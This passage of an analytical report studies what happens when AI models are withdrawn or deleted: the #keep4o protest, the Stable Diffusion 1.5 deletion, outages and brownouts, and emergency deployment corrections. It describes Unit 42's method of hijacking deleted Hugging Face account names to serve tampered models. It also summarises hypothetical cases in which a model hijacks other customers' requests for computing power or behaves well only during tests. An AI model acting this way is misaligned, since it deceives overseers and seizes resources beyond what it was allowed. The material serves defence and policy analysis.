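The protest on X used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts that used it between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages.

Wu first removed posts that were too short or vague to interpret, which left 57,419. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then used written definitions to label each post's main subject, up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and any demands. About 40% of the posts gave a reason.

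| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way it talked and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help and a history of working together | 11% |

The most common reason was personal, and people who gave practical reasons often gave personal ones too. Of the 2,597 posts that mentioned help with work, study or other everyday activities, or a shared history of doing them, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship. Someone who had spent a year writing a novel with GPT-4o might miss it both as a tool and as company, and might not be able to separate the two.

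This kind of dependence makes a fallback much less useful. When Cosmic replaced Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, its customers' agents could keep working. People who wanted to continue a conversation with GPT-4o could switch immediately to the newer GPT-5, but many didn't regard it as a substitute at all. Only 2.3% of all the posts were mainly about finding alternatives.

In 42% of the posts that contained a demand, people wanted OpenAI to restore or keep the model, and in 46% they wanted the company to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In about 12%, they asked for a fairer transition, such as more notice or a better replacement. In fewer than 4%, they asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, such as with open weights. Better notice would have addressed some of these complaints, but most of the people posting wanted a different decision.

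Wu's figures describe the protesters and don't measure how many GPT-4o users agreed with them. Users who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post under #keep4o. The average account posted about ten times, so a fairly small group of committed people could have produced much of the material.

The sorting is also uncertain. Wu checked the reasons on a sample of 200 posts by comparing the choices of five AI models and one human researcher. For the six reasons in the table, the human's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. This agreement is high enough to show that personal reasons were common, but too low to be sure of the order of reasons only a few points apart. Wu has not yet checked the subjects and demands this way.

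OpenAI also saw some of this attachment as a problem. In August 2025, it said one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o was a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". OpenAI may have been trying to remove some of what the protesters valued. A company in that position can't satisfy them by making the successor more like the original.

### How the cases compare

OpenAI had faced a similar protest in March 2023, when it gave users of Codex, its model for writing code, only a few days' notice of a shutdown. Many academics who had built experiments on Codex objected, and OpenAI agreed to keep it available to researchers.

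| Withdrawal | Time since release | Notice | What users could turn to | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, March 2023 | Over a year | A few days | OpenAI's newer models | Access for researchers |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A few days | None | The previous version, automatically | Nothing, because the update was faulty |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | None | GPT-5 | The model, later that month |
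| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | Newer models | Nothing |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Opus 4.8 and other models | The model, after 14 days, for selected US organisations |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Opus 4.8 and other models | The model, after 19 days, with a stricter classifier |

Time since release seems to matter most. Fable 5 was about as old as the packages npm lets authors remove within 72 hours of publication, and its suspension did little measurable damage even without notice. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months when OpenAI first removed it, and Codex had been available long enough to become part of academics' research. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5's users could blame the government and had reason to expect the model back, while GPT-4o's users knew that OpenAI had chosen to remove it.

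The effect of advance notice is harder to assess. More #keep4o posts appeared around the announced retirement in February 2026 than around the sudden removal in August 2025. But by February the protesters had had six months to organise, and this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. OpenAI also gave only fifteen days' notice, which is very little time for somebody who has used a model almost every day for more than a year.

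None of these withdrawals ended as quickly as left-pad's. The providers still had the weights, so the delays were rarely technical. OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back as soon as it decided to. Anthropic wanted to restore Fable 5 from the first evening, but it needed the government's permission, which it got only after training a new classifier.

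## What happens when published model weights are deleted?

Anyone who has downloaded open weights can put them online again, whereas only OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o. In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-weight model that generates images from text. Copies remained easy to find, but software that requested the model by its official name stopped working.

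### How software finds a model

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was on Hugging Face, a hub where developers publish models. Each model there has a repository, which holds its files and a history of changes. The model's full name combines the owner's account name and the model name, so Runway's was runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5. When a developer puts that name in a program, Hugging Face's software downloads the files and saves them in a folder called a cache for the program to reuse.

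By default, the program gets the latest version of the files, but a developer can pin the request to one commit, a saved state of the repository. Pinning doesn't help if the owner deletes the repository, because the commit's identifier, like a lockfile, doesn't contain the files it refers to.

Owners on Hugging Face seem about as free to remove repositories as package authors on npm were to remove packages before left-pad. An owner can delete a repository or make it private, which gives everyone else a "not found" error. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* mentions no check for dependents and no required notice. Unlike yanking, making a repository private shuts out existing users as well as new ones.

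An owner who regrets a deletion may be unable to undo it. Hugging Face warns programmers that deleting a repository is "an irreversible process". In *Accidentally deleted my Space*, a forum thread from 2026, a user who had deleted an app by mistake learned that only Hugging Face might be able to recover it, using internal means. Nobody in the thread knew of an official procedure.

### Why Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5

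The model had caused arguments since Runway released it in 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power, asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of Stability's intellectual property. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew its request.

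A much more serious objection came in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel, who wrote the report, urged legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those that had no safeguards and were often used to make abusive images.

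Runway's model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) cites a count of over 6 million downloads in the month before it disappeared, more than any other image generator on the site. (That isn't 6 million people, since automated systems may download the same model again and again.)

Runway removed it on Thursday 29 August 2024. In a statement the next day, the company gave only one reason, calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

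Others suspected that Runway was responding to pressure. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public. The IEEE Spectrum article, written by people who had been questioning the companies involved, counted the removal as a victory that came "seemingly in response to our questions". Hugging Face told them that it hadn't taken the model down, and Runway didn't reply. The timing makes their explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, and Runway could also have been planning the removal and brought it forward.

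### What stopped working

Anyone who requested the model by its official name without a saved copy now got an error with no explanation. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, who wanted to train the model further, mistook the error for a licensing problem and asked Hugging Face to reset their licence status. Another user explained that Runway's repository was gone and suggested one with the same content, stable-diffusion-v1-5/stable-diffusion-v1-5.

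Some people got errors even though they had the weights. They were using Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, to open a model stored as a single file. Such a file contains the weights but may lack the configuration, a short description of the model's structure that the library needs to put the weights in the right places. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the library tries to infer which repository to take the configuration from. For models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it used Runway's repository.

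Dhruv Nair, who works on Diffusers, posted a workaround after the deletion. People with Runway's repository in their cache could keep using it, and everyone else could tell the library to read the configuration from another repository based on the same model.

| What the user had on their computer | What the program still needed from Runway's page | Result after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole model | Failed until the developer changed the name |
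| Runway's repository, in the cache | Nothing | Kept working |
| A related model in a single file, and Runway's repository in the cache | Nothing | Kept working |
| A related model in a single file only | The configuration | Failed until the user named another repository |

The last row is the closest parallel to left-pad. A user could have several gigabytes of weights, trained by someone with no connection to Runway, and be unable to load them because a small text file was missing.

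The repair was also slower than npm's in one respect, because every project that used the model's name had to change its own code. Westland could reuse left-pad's name, but a model's name on Hugging Face includes its owner's account. As long as Runway kept its account, volunteers could restore the model only under a name other than runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5. In *Change model repo id*, a Hugging Face employee, hysts, updated the name by hand for one project. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai left a note on the page of an add-on that needed the model, telling users to find another copy.

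The visible damage was still much smaller than left-pad's. Iaso (2025), in *AI's Impending Left-pad Scenario*, raised the fear that trouble with some large model would cause even more disruption than left-pad did. Iaso was writing for a company that sells storage for such models, nearly six months after Runway had deleted the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face. That deletion left behind mostly forum posts and small repairs like these. Caches probably explain much of the difference, since a program that has already saved the model doesn't need to download it again, whereas automated builds in 2016 kept requesting left-pad from npm.

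### The disappearance of Stable Diffusion 2

On 14 November 2025, users began reporting that several of Stability AI's pages for Stable Diffusion 2 had disappeared too. In *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*, a user could not convert a file already on their computer because Diffusers, as before, tried to fetch a configuration from a missing page, this time the one for version 2.1.

An image-generation exercise in an online course also broke. It was supposed to use a copy of the model supplied with the course. In *Repository Not Found for url*, xzhang14 reported that the folder containing this copy was missing, so the program tried to load the model from Hugging Face, which also failed. A staff member fixed the exercise by adding a local copy.

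That staff member believed the model now required a login, while someone else in the thread said it no longer existed. The error message didn't show who was right, because it included suggestions to check both the name and the user's login.

It is also uncertain who removed the pages. Stability AI probably did, since they were in its account, but Hugging Face can also remove content. lzwjava reports in *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository* that Stability AI retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 to tidy up its range of models and prepare for the EU's AI Act. But an AI model wrote that page, so its explanation is only a lead to check against a statement from the company.

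Some users missed the old model for much the same reasons that others missed GPT-4o. In *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, one person asked for the model back because its pictures felt more artistic and less "polished" than those from newer versions. Another was willing to pay for hosting. A volunteer then put a working version online without needing to persuade Stability AI.

### Who may make copies

The licence of Stable Diffusion 1.5 permits such copies. During the 2022 dispute, a commenter quoted its terms, which give everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to reproduce and distribute the model. Runway could stop offering the model, but it couldn't revoke that right.

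Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who makes a repository public grants every other user an irrevocable licence to copy and distribute its contents through the site. The May 2026 version of the terms has the same clause, according to ConductAtlas' *Public Repository Irrevocable User License* (2026). If an owner closes their account, Hugging Face tries to delete the contents of their repositories within 90 days, but it doesn't delete other people's copies.

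This left newcomers with several copies to choose from and no official one. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* states that the copy has no connection to Runway, but its sample code loads the model from a different account, sd-legacy. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* directs readers to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so a match is good evidence that nobody has altered the weights. But that check requires a trustworthy record of the original hash, and the obvious place to find one was the page that Runway deleted. The licence can also be hard to find. ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-unet*, which offers one component of the model, still refers readers to Runway's old page for the full terms.

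### When a stranger takes the old name

The owner's name protects users only while the owner keeps the account. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then publish a different model at the old address, and programs that still used that address would download it. npm uses placeholders to block such takeovers.

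To explain the danger, Unit 42 invented a company called DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, dental software that requests DentalAI/toothfAIry starts to fail, which gives its developers a chance to notice. If an attacker then registers the DentalAI name and uploads an altered model, the software works again but may give wrong diagnoses.

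A sale of the company is worse for users because the model can later be replaced without causing an error. When a new owner moves toothfAIry to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the developers of the dental software have no reason to change their code. But if DentalAI's old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name and uploads an altered model at the old address, the software will load that model instead of the genuine one.

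Unit 42 then tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the team registered the name of one such owner and uploaded a replacement model that gave the team access to the machine running the model. They removed the harmful part after the test. A customer who picked one of these models from Google's or Microsoft's catalogue might never have visited Hugging Face. Unit 42 also found thousands of public software projects that requested models under names anyone could register.

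Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose owners have gone and blocks customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote afterwards that the risk remained. *Repository Settings* explains how to rename or transfer a repository, but not who may take the name of a deleted account. The problem also exists outside AI. GitHub's *Renaming an organization* warns that others can take an organisation's old name and override the redirects, although GitHub has special rules for heavily used repositories.

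Developers can protect themselves by pinning the model to an exact commit. An attacker can copy the name, but an altered model would have a different commit identifier, so the pinned request should fail instead of loading it. npm's ban on reusing version numbers protects its users in the same way. Unit 42 also recommends keeping a checked copy in storage the developer controls, which guards against deletion as well.

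Some older model files can contain hidden programs, so Iaso advises developers to use formats designed to prevent this. But a file in one of these formats can still contain weights that someone has trained to give bad answers.

### Models built on a deleted model

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was itself built on an earlier version. According to the model card that flishh copied, its developers trained version 1.2 for another 595,000 steps to make it. They then trained 1.5 for 440,000 more steps to make a version that fills in missing parts of a picture. Other people also trained 1.5 further, or trained small add-ons for it like the LoRA ones described earlier.

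Nobody has a complete count of these descendants. refiners' *Stable Diffusion 1.5*, a Hugging Face page for one component of the model, lists that component among 2,755 add-ons for a single base model, which the page doesn't name but is presumably Stable Diffusion 1.5. That figure excludes fully retrained models and anything on other sites. IEEE Spectrum reported hundreds of derivative models on Civitai, another site for sharing image generators.

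A fault in a base model can spread to every model derived from it, and correcting the source doesn't automatically correct those models. By August 2024, LAION had removed more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images from its dataset. This helps anyone who trains a new model on the dataset, but it doesn't change models trained on the old version. Stability AI also said it had used filtered data for later models, but this didn't fix the descendants of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

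Deleting the original weights neither repairs nor disables the models derived from them. With ordinary packages, a repair such as Lydell's can reach dependents through a version range, but a retrained model has no such link to its base. It contains an altered copy of the base's weights, so its developer would have to repeat the training on a corrected base. An add-on still needs its base, but any of the re-uploaded copies will work.

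### Deletion as a recall

Thiel had hoped to make the older Stable Diffusion disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet, as Fortune put it, but Runway's deletion fell far short of that. When IEEE Spectrum reported the deletion, the model was still on Civitai, whose spokesperson said the company would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Hugging Face itself now has several copies. People who still relied on the official name, like aki0327, noticed that Runway's page was gone, but someone who had saved the model to make abusive images had no reason to.

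A hub can do more than an owner because it can also remove other people's copies. After files from Stability AI's later model SDXL leaked, a Hugging Face employee, multimodalart, told the owner of a repository in another thread, *Report: Legal issue(s)*, that Hugging Face would make it private until the leaked files were gone. The owner deleted them. Stability AI could object to those copies as infringements, but the licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 permits copying, so a hub would have to rely on its own content rules to remove copies of that model. Hugging Face's terms let it remove anything it has a concern about.

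IEEE Spectrum's article called for platforms to remove every model known to have been trained on abuse images and refuse to host it again. Platforms can catch exact copies fairly easily because they have the same hash. But changing one number in the weights changes the hash, and a retrained version may share few numbers with the original. To catch these, a platform would have to examine models one by one or trust what uploaders say about their origins.

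Even a thorough removal from one site may only move the models to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models made to depict real people, which users had been using to make nonconsensual pornography. It gave uploaders a short period before the removal. Users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and put them on Hugging Face, where 404 Media found them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Advance notice gives people with a legitimate need for a model time to save it, but in this case it also gave users time to save models that Civitai had good reason to ban.

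Hubs have more control over apps that run on their own computers. Hugging Face's version, called Spaces, lets people use a model without downloading it or owning a powerful machine. In July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face who is responsible for preventing misuse of these tools, and how people can report one used to make intimate images of them without their consent. If Hugging Face shuts down a Space, everyone who relied on it loses access at once, as with any hosted model. Some will copy the app first, but they then need somewhere to run it, which rules out many casual users whom deleting a file would not have stopped.

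## How well does a withdrawal show who depends on a model?

People downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than 6 million times in its last month on Runway's page, yet the page's deletion led to little more than forum posts and small repairs. Perhaps few of them needed the page, or many did but left no public trace. A withdrawal is a rough measure of who depends on a model because it shows who notices when the model is gone. It is good at finding constant users but often misses occasional ones, and it gives only a vague idea of how much anyone has lost.

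### Use, substitutes and importance

Dependence on a model can mean at least three things: how often someone calls the model (use), whether anything else would do the same job (substitutability), and what the person loses if they have to go without it (importance).

Left-pad was very widely used, but Westland published a substitute within ten minutes. Some of GPT-4o's users would not accept any substitute. The amount of use can also differ from importance. A clinic might use a model once a year to translate its emergency instructions, while a shop uses the same model to write 10,000 product descriptions a day. The shop accounts for nearly all the use, but the clinic could lose more if the model were withdrawn.

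npm can count public dependents and downloads, which are both measures of use. An AI provider has better figures, because every call to a hosted model comes through an account. But one account may belong to a company like Cosmic, whose own customers the provider can't identify. The provider also can't tell what most answers are for. A summary of a medical paper might go to a student revising for an exam or to a doctor choosing a treatment.

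*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea tried to work without language models for four days and made a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one. A graduate student stopped polishing the English in messages to a professor and put other tasks off until the study ended. Another student gave up on organising information. A private English teacher had to rearrange a schedule or work overtime because finding materials took so long. Two participants found that asking other people was sometimes more helpful than asking a model. A provider's records would not distinguish between these cases, because they would show only that the participants had made no calls.

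### What researchers have learned from outages

Outages happen often enough for researchers to use them as experiments. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared a registry of AI outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated traders compete for small profits, such as those from price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records both trades and new trading programs, so Wu could check separately whether traders were still releasing programs and whether their existing programs were still running.

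In Wu's statistical model, an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI cut the number of addresses releasing a new trading program that day to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval: 49% to 92%). (An address is roughly a trader, though one trader can have several.) Over four days, the total was about 15% below normal. The same group of traders released other kinds of program at close to the normal rate, so a general slowdown probably doesn't explain the drop. Arbitrage programs that were already running traded at 99% of their usual rate during outages, so these traders seem to need AI to write their software but not to run it.

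New releases were also down by about a third two days after the outage, a drop that anyone who stopped measuring when the service came back would have missed. Wenbin Wu suggests that the outage had interrupted programs at an earlier stage of development.

Wu can't separate how many traders use a service from how easily they can replace it, because the blockchain doesn't record which traders use AI or which switch to another provider during an outage. A fall of one third could mean that a third of the traders relied on the failed service and none found a substitute, or that two thirds relied on it and half of them switched.

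A drop that merely coincides with an outage can also mislead. Liquidations, in which a trader repays part of a borrower's debt in return for discounted collateral, fell to about a quarter of their normal level during outages in one of Wu's samples and to about half in another. But liquidations depend on price movements, and in one comparison they were already low before the outages began. Wu left the shortfall unexplained.

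Outages have also revealed users nobody had counted. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, estimated that trading volume among retail investors (people investing their own money) fell by 5.6%. This is good evidence that some investors use ChatGPT when they trade. It doesn't show how important the model is to them, because some of the trades they missed may have been bad ones.

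Heavy use can leave people less dependent. Wenbin Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it.

### How long an outage must last

If a company runs a job once every 30 days, at a time unrelated to an outage, the chance that the outage interrupts the job is the outage's length divided by 30 days. For an outage of 2.5 hours, about as long as left-pad's, the chance is about 0.35%. For an outage of 18 days, slightly shorter than the suspension of Fable 5, it is 60%.

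| How often the job runs | Chance of interruption in 2.5 hours | In 48 hours | In 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every day | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 7 days | 1.5% | 29% | 100% |
| Every 30 days | 0.35% | 6.7% | 60% |
| Every 90 days | 0.12% | 2.2% | 20% |
| Every 365 days | 0.03% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

If 1,000 companies each ran one job a month, spread evenly over the month, the short outage would interrupt three or four of them and the long one about 600. In practice, many companies run reports on the first of the month, so an outage that morning would affect far more of them than one on the 12th. The clinic that uses a model once a year would probably notice neither outage.

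A longer outage doesn't help show who depends on a model if the model is new. Fable 5 was unavailable long enough to interrupt most monthly jobs, but hardly anyone could have set one up in the three days it had been available. Its suspension is therefore little guide to how the same outage would affect businesses that had used a model for a year.

### Why the counts can be wrong

In 2016 npm saw hundreds of failures a minute, but many may have been repeats from the same dependents, because programs often retry automatically after an error. A program that retries every minute during a 2.5-hour outage produces about 150 failures, while a monthly report that fails once and isn't retried produces one. A provider can correct for this by counting accounts instead of failed requests, although a service like OpenRouter would then count as a single customer.

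Counts of outages have a similar problem, because one outage can produce many reports. During an outage in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 hourly reports in a row about its Kimi models. Wenbin Wu merged duplicates like these, reducing 5,291 reports from 17 model developers to 3,085 incidents.

Counting complaints or repairs after a withdrawal underestimates how many customers depend on the model, because some haven't noticed that their requests are failing. The provider can still see those failed requests.

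A fallback also hides who depends on a model. Databricks, a data company that offers other developers' models to its customers, sometimes sends requests for a retired model to a similar version when the developer gives too little notice. If the developer gives two weeks' notice instead of 30 days, Databricks redirects requests for another two weeks, provided the replacement is compatible and costs the same. The redirection helps customers, but those who missed the announcement won't see an error until it ends.

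Restoring the original quickly also hides some of the people who depend on it. left-pad was back by 4:55 pm, so a developer who first tried to build a project that evening had no reason to learn that it depended on left-pad. People who can postpone a task may also wait, as some of Oh and colleagues' participants did, so a short outage can't show what they would do if the model never came back.

### Planned outages

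Some companies cause short outages on purpose to find out who isn't prepared for a longer one. Google has done this with Chubby, an internal service that programs on many machines use to coordinate their work. Chubby's worldwide failures were so rare that teams at Google built services that couldn't work without it, and when it did fail, the public often noticed.

*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, explains that users build on the reliability they actually get, whatever the owner has promised. Google therefore sets a target for Chubby's availability and tries not to exceed it by much. If real failures in a quarter haven't brought availability down to the target, Google takes Chubby down deliberately. At the 99.95% target the chapter gives for Google Compute Engine, Chubby could be down for about 65 minutes in a 90-day quarter. That would expose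 a service that needs Chubby constantly, but would have only a 0.15% chance of interrupting a monthly job.

Google can tell its own teams to fix whatever breaks. GitHub has tried a similar test on outside customers, using what it calls brownouts, short periods in which it turns off a feature before removing it for good. According to GitHub's *Deprecating password authentication* (2020), the aim was to set off alerts on customers' systems, "assuming there are any". Requests that used a password failed for three hours in the morning and three in the afternoon, UTC, on two days about four weeks apart. GitHub chose the same hours on both days, so a job that ran daily at noon UTC would have missed all four brownouts.

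GitHub made its later tests longer. When it removed another old way of signing in, its *Brownout Notice* (2021) for June announced 24 hours of intermittent errors, and its *Brownout Notice* (2021) for August announced 48. GitHub (2026) planned to block outdated versions of a program that customers run on their own machines. It decided to intermittently refuse new registrations at first, and to interrupt jobs as well later.

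These tests have sometimes worked. In a bug report for Jenkins, a tool that builds software automatically, a developer described an error that had disappeared overnight when a brownout ended, but still asked for a fix because the error would return when GitHub permanently removed password access. A brownout can also change the owner's plans. In March 2022 GitHub turned off some old addresses in its programming interface for 12 hours. The results gave it "a new understanding" of the effect on customers, and it postponed removing the addresses permanently, according to GitHub's *Paused* (2022).

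Other customers didn't understand what was happening. A user named sglanger, in *Password "brownout"*, had missed the schedule and got an error message linking to a page that didn't give the dates. Another user in the thread reported errors that GitHub's staff thought had a different cause, but had already lost interest in the explanation, writing "never mind, today it works again".

GitHub has since used brownouts on GitHub Models, a service that gave developers access to AI models from several companies. GitHub (2026) closed it to new customers in June, scheduled brownouts for 16 and 23 July, and shut it down on 30 July. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI almost daily, didn't find out until 9 August, when an automated job failed with an error message that still referred to a temporary brownout. Willison had used the service to write short summaries of folders, and replaced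 it with an OpenAI model. So the closure did eventually reveal someone who depended on the service, but he could easily replace it and had lost little.

### What a planned outage would cost a model's users

To run such a test, a provider would have to interrupt working products. Verint's software handles 5.3 million chats a month, or about 7,400 an hour on average. If every chat needed the model and Verint had no fallback, a three-hour brownout would affect about 22,000 chats. Some people might lose access during an urgent conversation.

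The provider could reduce the harm by cutting off a randomly chosen 1% of accounts at a time. Comparing them with the other 99% would help rule out coincidences like the fall in liquidations. *Beyond Code* (2025) makes this kind of comparison between software developers in Italy, which temporarily lost access to ChatGPT in 2023, and others in France and Portugal, 88,022 GitHub users in all. But a random test still harms the customers in the 1%, who have no say in it.

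Asking for volunteers would be fairer, but the people who depend most on a model may refuse. One participant in Oh and colleagues' study wouldn't have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. An announced test also gives customers time to prepare, which the order against Fable 5 did not. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from that order that a government can have a commercial model withdrawn at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy for customers.

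Even a well-run test withdrawal would miss much of the dependence on a model. A customer with a fallback model would appear safe, although the fallback might be giving worse answers. Someone attached to GPT-4o could wait a few hours for it to return. A researcher who will need the model in two years to repeat an experiment wouldn't notice the test.

Model providers already have far more unplanned outages than Chubby did. By Wenbin Wu's count, Anthropic's services for developers had 303 disruptions lasting between one and 24 hours from January 2025 to October 2026, and OpenAI's had 175. These totaled about 1,700 hours, though a disruption can mean more errors than usual rather than a complete stop. Customers are therefore used to failed requests, but they usually respond by retrying until the service comes back, which doesn't help when a model is retired.

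### Mapping dependents without an outage

Researchers can also look for dependents without withdrawing a model. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 AI applications from Hugging Face and recorded which models each one listed. Only 2,008 listed any. These applications used 2,975 models between them, 2,059 of which appeared in just one application. The most widely used model that Ma and colleagues mention, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, appeared in 64.

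They then traced which models developers had made by training other models further. Of the 109,211 models they found, 98,436 (90.1%) descended from 161 original models. Most of the models therefore come from a small number of families, even though the applications seem to depend on thousands of different ones.

If someone deleted the 161, not all of the 98,436 models would stop working. Fully retrained models would survive, as the descendants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. The family tree is more useful for finding models that might have inherited a fault. It also relies on what developers choose to write about their models, a limitation Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

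Another method is to search code for the names of the models it loads. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) does this for Hugging Face models in public GitHub projects with at least five stars. It excludes projects whose code doesn't contain the model's name, for example because the name comes from a private setting. It also can't find private applications, the same gap that left Cool Kids Club unprotected under npm's rule.

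Kim points out that maps like these mostly cover open-weight models and leave out commercial services, which Kim considers the main way businesses use AI. A provider could make its own map from its accounts. That map could include a customer who calls the model once a year, whom a short outage would almost certainly not reveal. The provider would still have to ask customers whether another model would do and, if not, what they would lose.

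### Does easy reversal leave people unprepared?

Dependents might learn less from a quickly reversed withdrawal than from a permanent one, because they have less reason to prepare for the next withdrawal if npm restores the package or OpenAI brings back GPT-4o.

Kim's results give little evidence that a permanent retirement teaches developers to prepare for the next one. All the retirements Kim studied for timing were permanent, yet in the small sample of projects that went through more than one, later migrations were late as often as the first. The developers did get faster at repairs, with the median falling from 45 days after shutdown to 22, so they seem to have learned how to fix the problem but not to check for the next deadline.

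This is only an indirect test, because Kim has no group of developers whose model came back. Those developers may prepare even less. But if permanent retirements also leave most people unprepared, easy reversal can't be the main reason they are unprepared.

Google restores Chubby after every planned outage, yet still expects its teams to remove the dependencies the outage exposes. But these outages recur, and the affected teams work for Google. Even a single reversed withdrawal can lead to a lasting repair if someone who can fix the dependency notices, as when Lydell updated line-numbers the day after npm restored left-pad.

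## When should safety outweigh the needs of those who depend on a model?

npm's rule makes a package harder to remove as more people come to depend on it. If AI developers applied that rule to a dangerous model, they would protect it most when it could do the most harm, because a popular model gives more people a chance to misuse it and passes its faults on to more products.

npm avoids this problem with malware by removing it whoever depends on it. But a malicious package has no legitimate use, while a model that helps an attacker break into a network may also help thousands of developers secure theirs. A provider that discovers such a danger has to decide how much of the service to take away, and how quickly.

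### Restrictions short of a shutdown

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed a plan with five kinds of response to hosted models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They expected tests before release to miss some dangers, because users may find new ways to misuse a model, outside developers may connect it to tools that extend its abilities, and a deceptive model might behave well only during the tests.

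| Response | Example | Who loses something |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or serve only approved customers | The excluded users |
| Limit how often people use the model | Cap the number of requests per hour | Mostly heavy users |
| Restrict abilities or features | Filter out malware, or turn off fine-tuning | Users of that feature |
| Restrict purposes | Forbid high-stakes uses, or stop the model browsing the web | Products built for that purpose |
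| Shut the model down | Take it off the market, or delete it | Everyone |

Providers can combine a rollback with exemptions for some customers. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises its limit on requests per hour, and people start running AI agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit but exempts pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

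In another case, a leaked model helps people defeat the safeguards of a hosted one, which then explains how to make airborne rabies. The company considers serving only approved customers, but attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it cuts everyone off. A targeted restriction works only if the provider can tell whom to exclude. Anthropic couldn't do this when it received the order against Fable 5.

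The third case happens overnight. A model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power, and an automatic limit on unsatisfactory answers cuts off all but essential users. By 5 am the security team has found signs of a hack but doesn't know the cause, and the chief executive is asleep. The team leader consults the company's emergency plan and shuts the model down without further approval. The company then refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked for the same behaviour, which earlier versions may share. This is awkward for customers, because an earlier version is often the easiest fallback.

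O'Brien and colleagues want providers to settle as much of this as possible beforehand. Providers should set thresholds for acting, decide who can order a shutdown, and agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers, such as older software or human operators. Their contracts should also exempt emergencies from any guarantee of uninterrupted service. Otherwise, a provider could feel pressure to restore a dangerous model to meet the guarantee.

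They also worried that providers would become less willing to act as more products came to rely on their models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. A company with thousands of business customers has more to lose, and a less cautious rival may gain the customers it cuts off. One suggestion in the paper is for AI companies to pool such losses through mutual insurance, as shipowners do.

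*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later presented these responses as one of several layers of defence, to deal with dangers that testing before release had missed. Neither plan does much about open weights. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large AI services run on cloud companies' machines, so those companies could help find and stop a harmful open-weight model running at scale.

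### What a withdrawal costs and prevents

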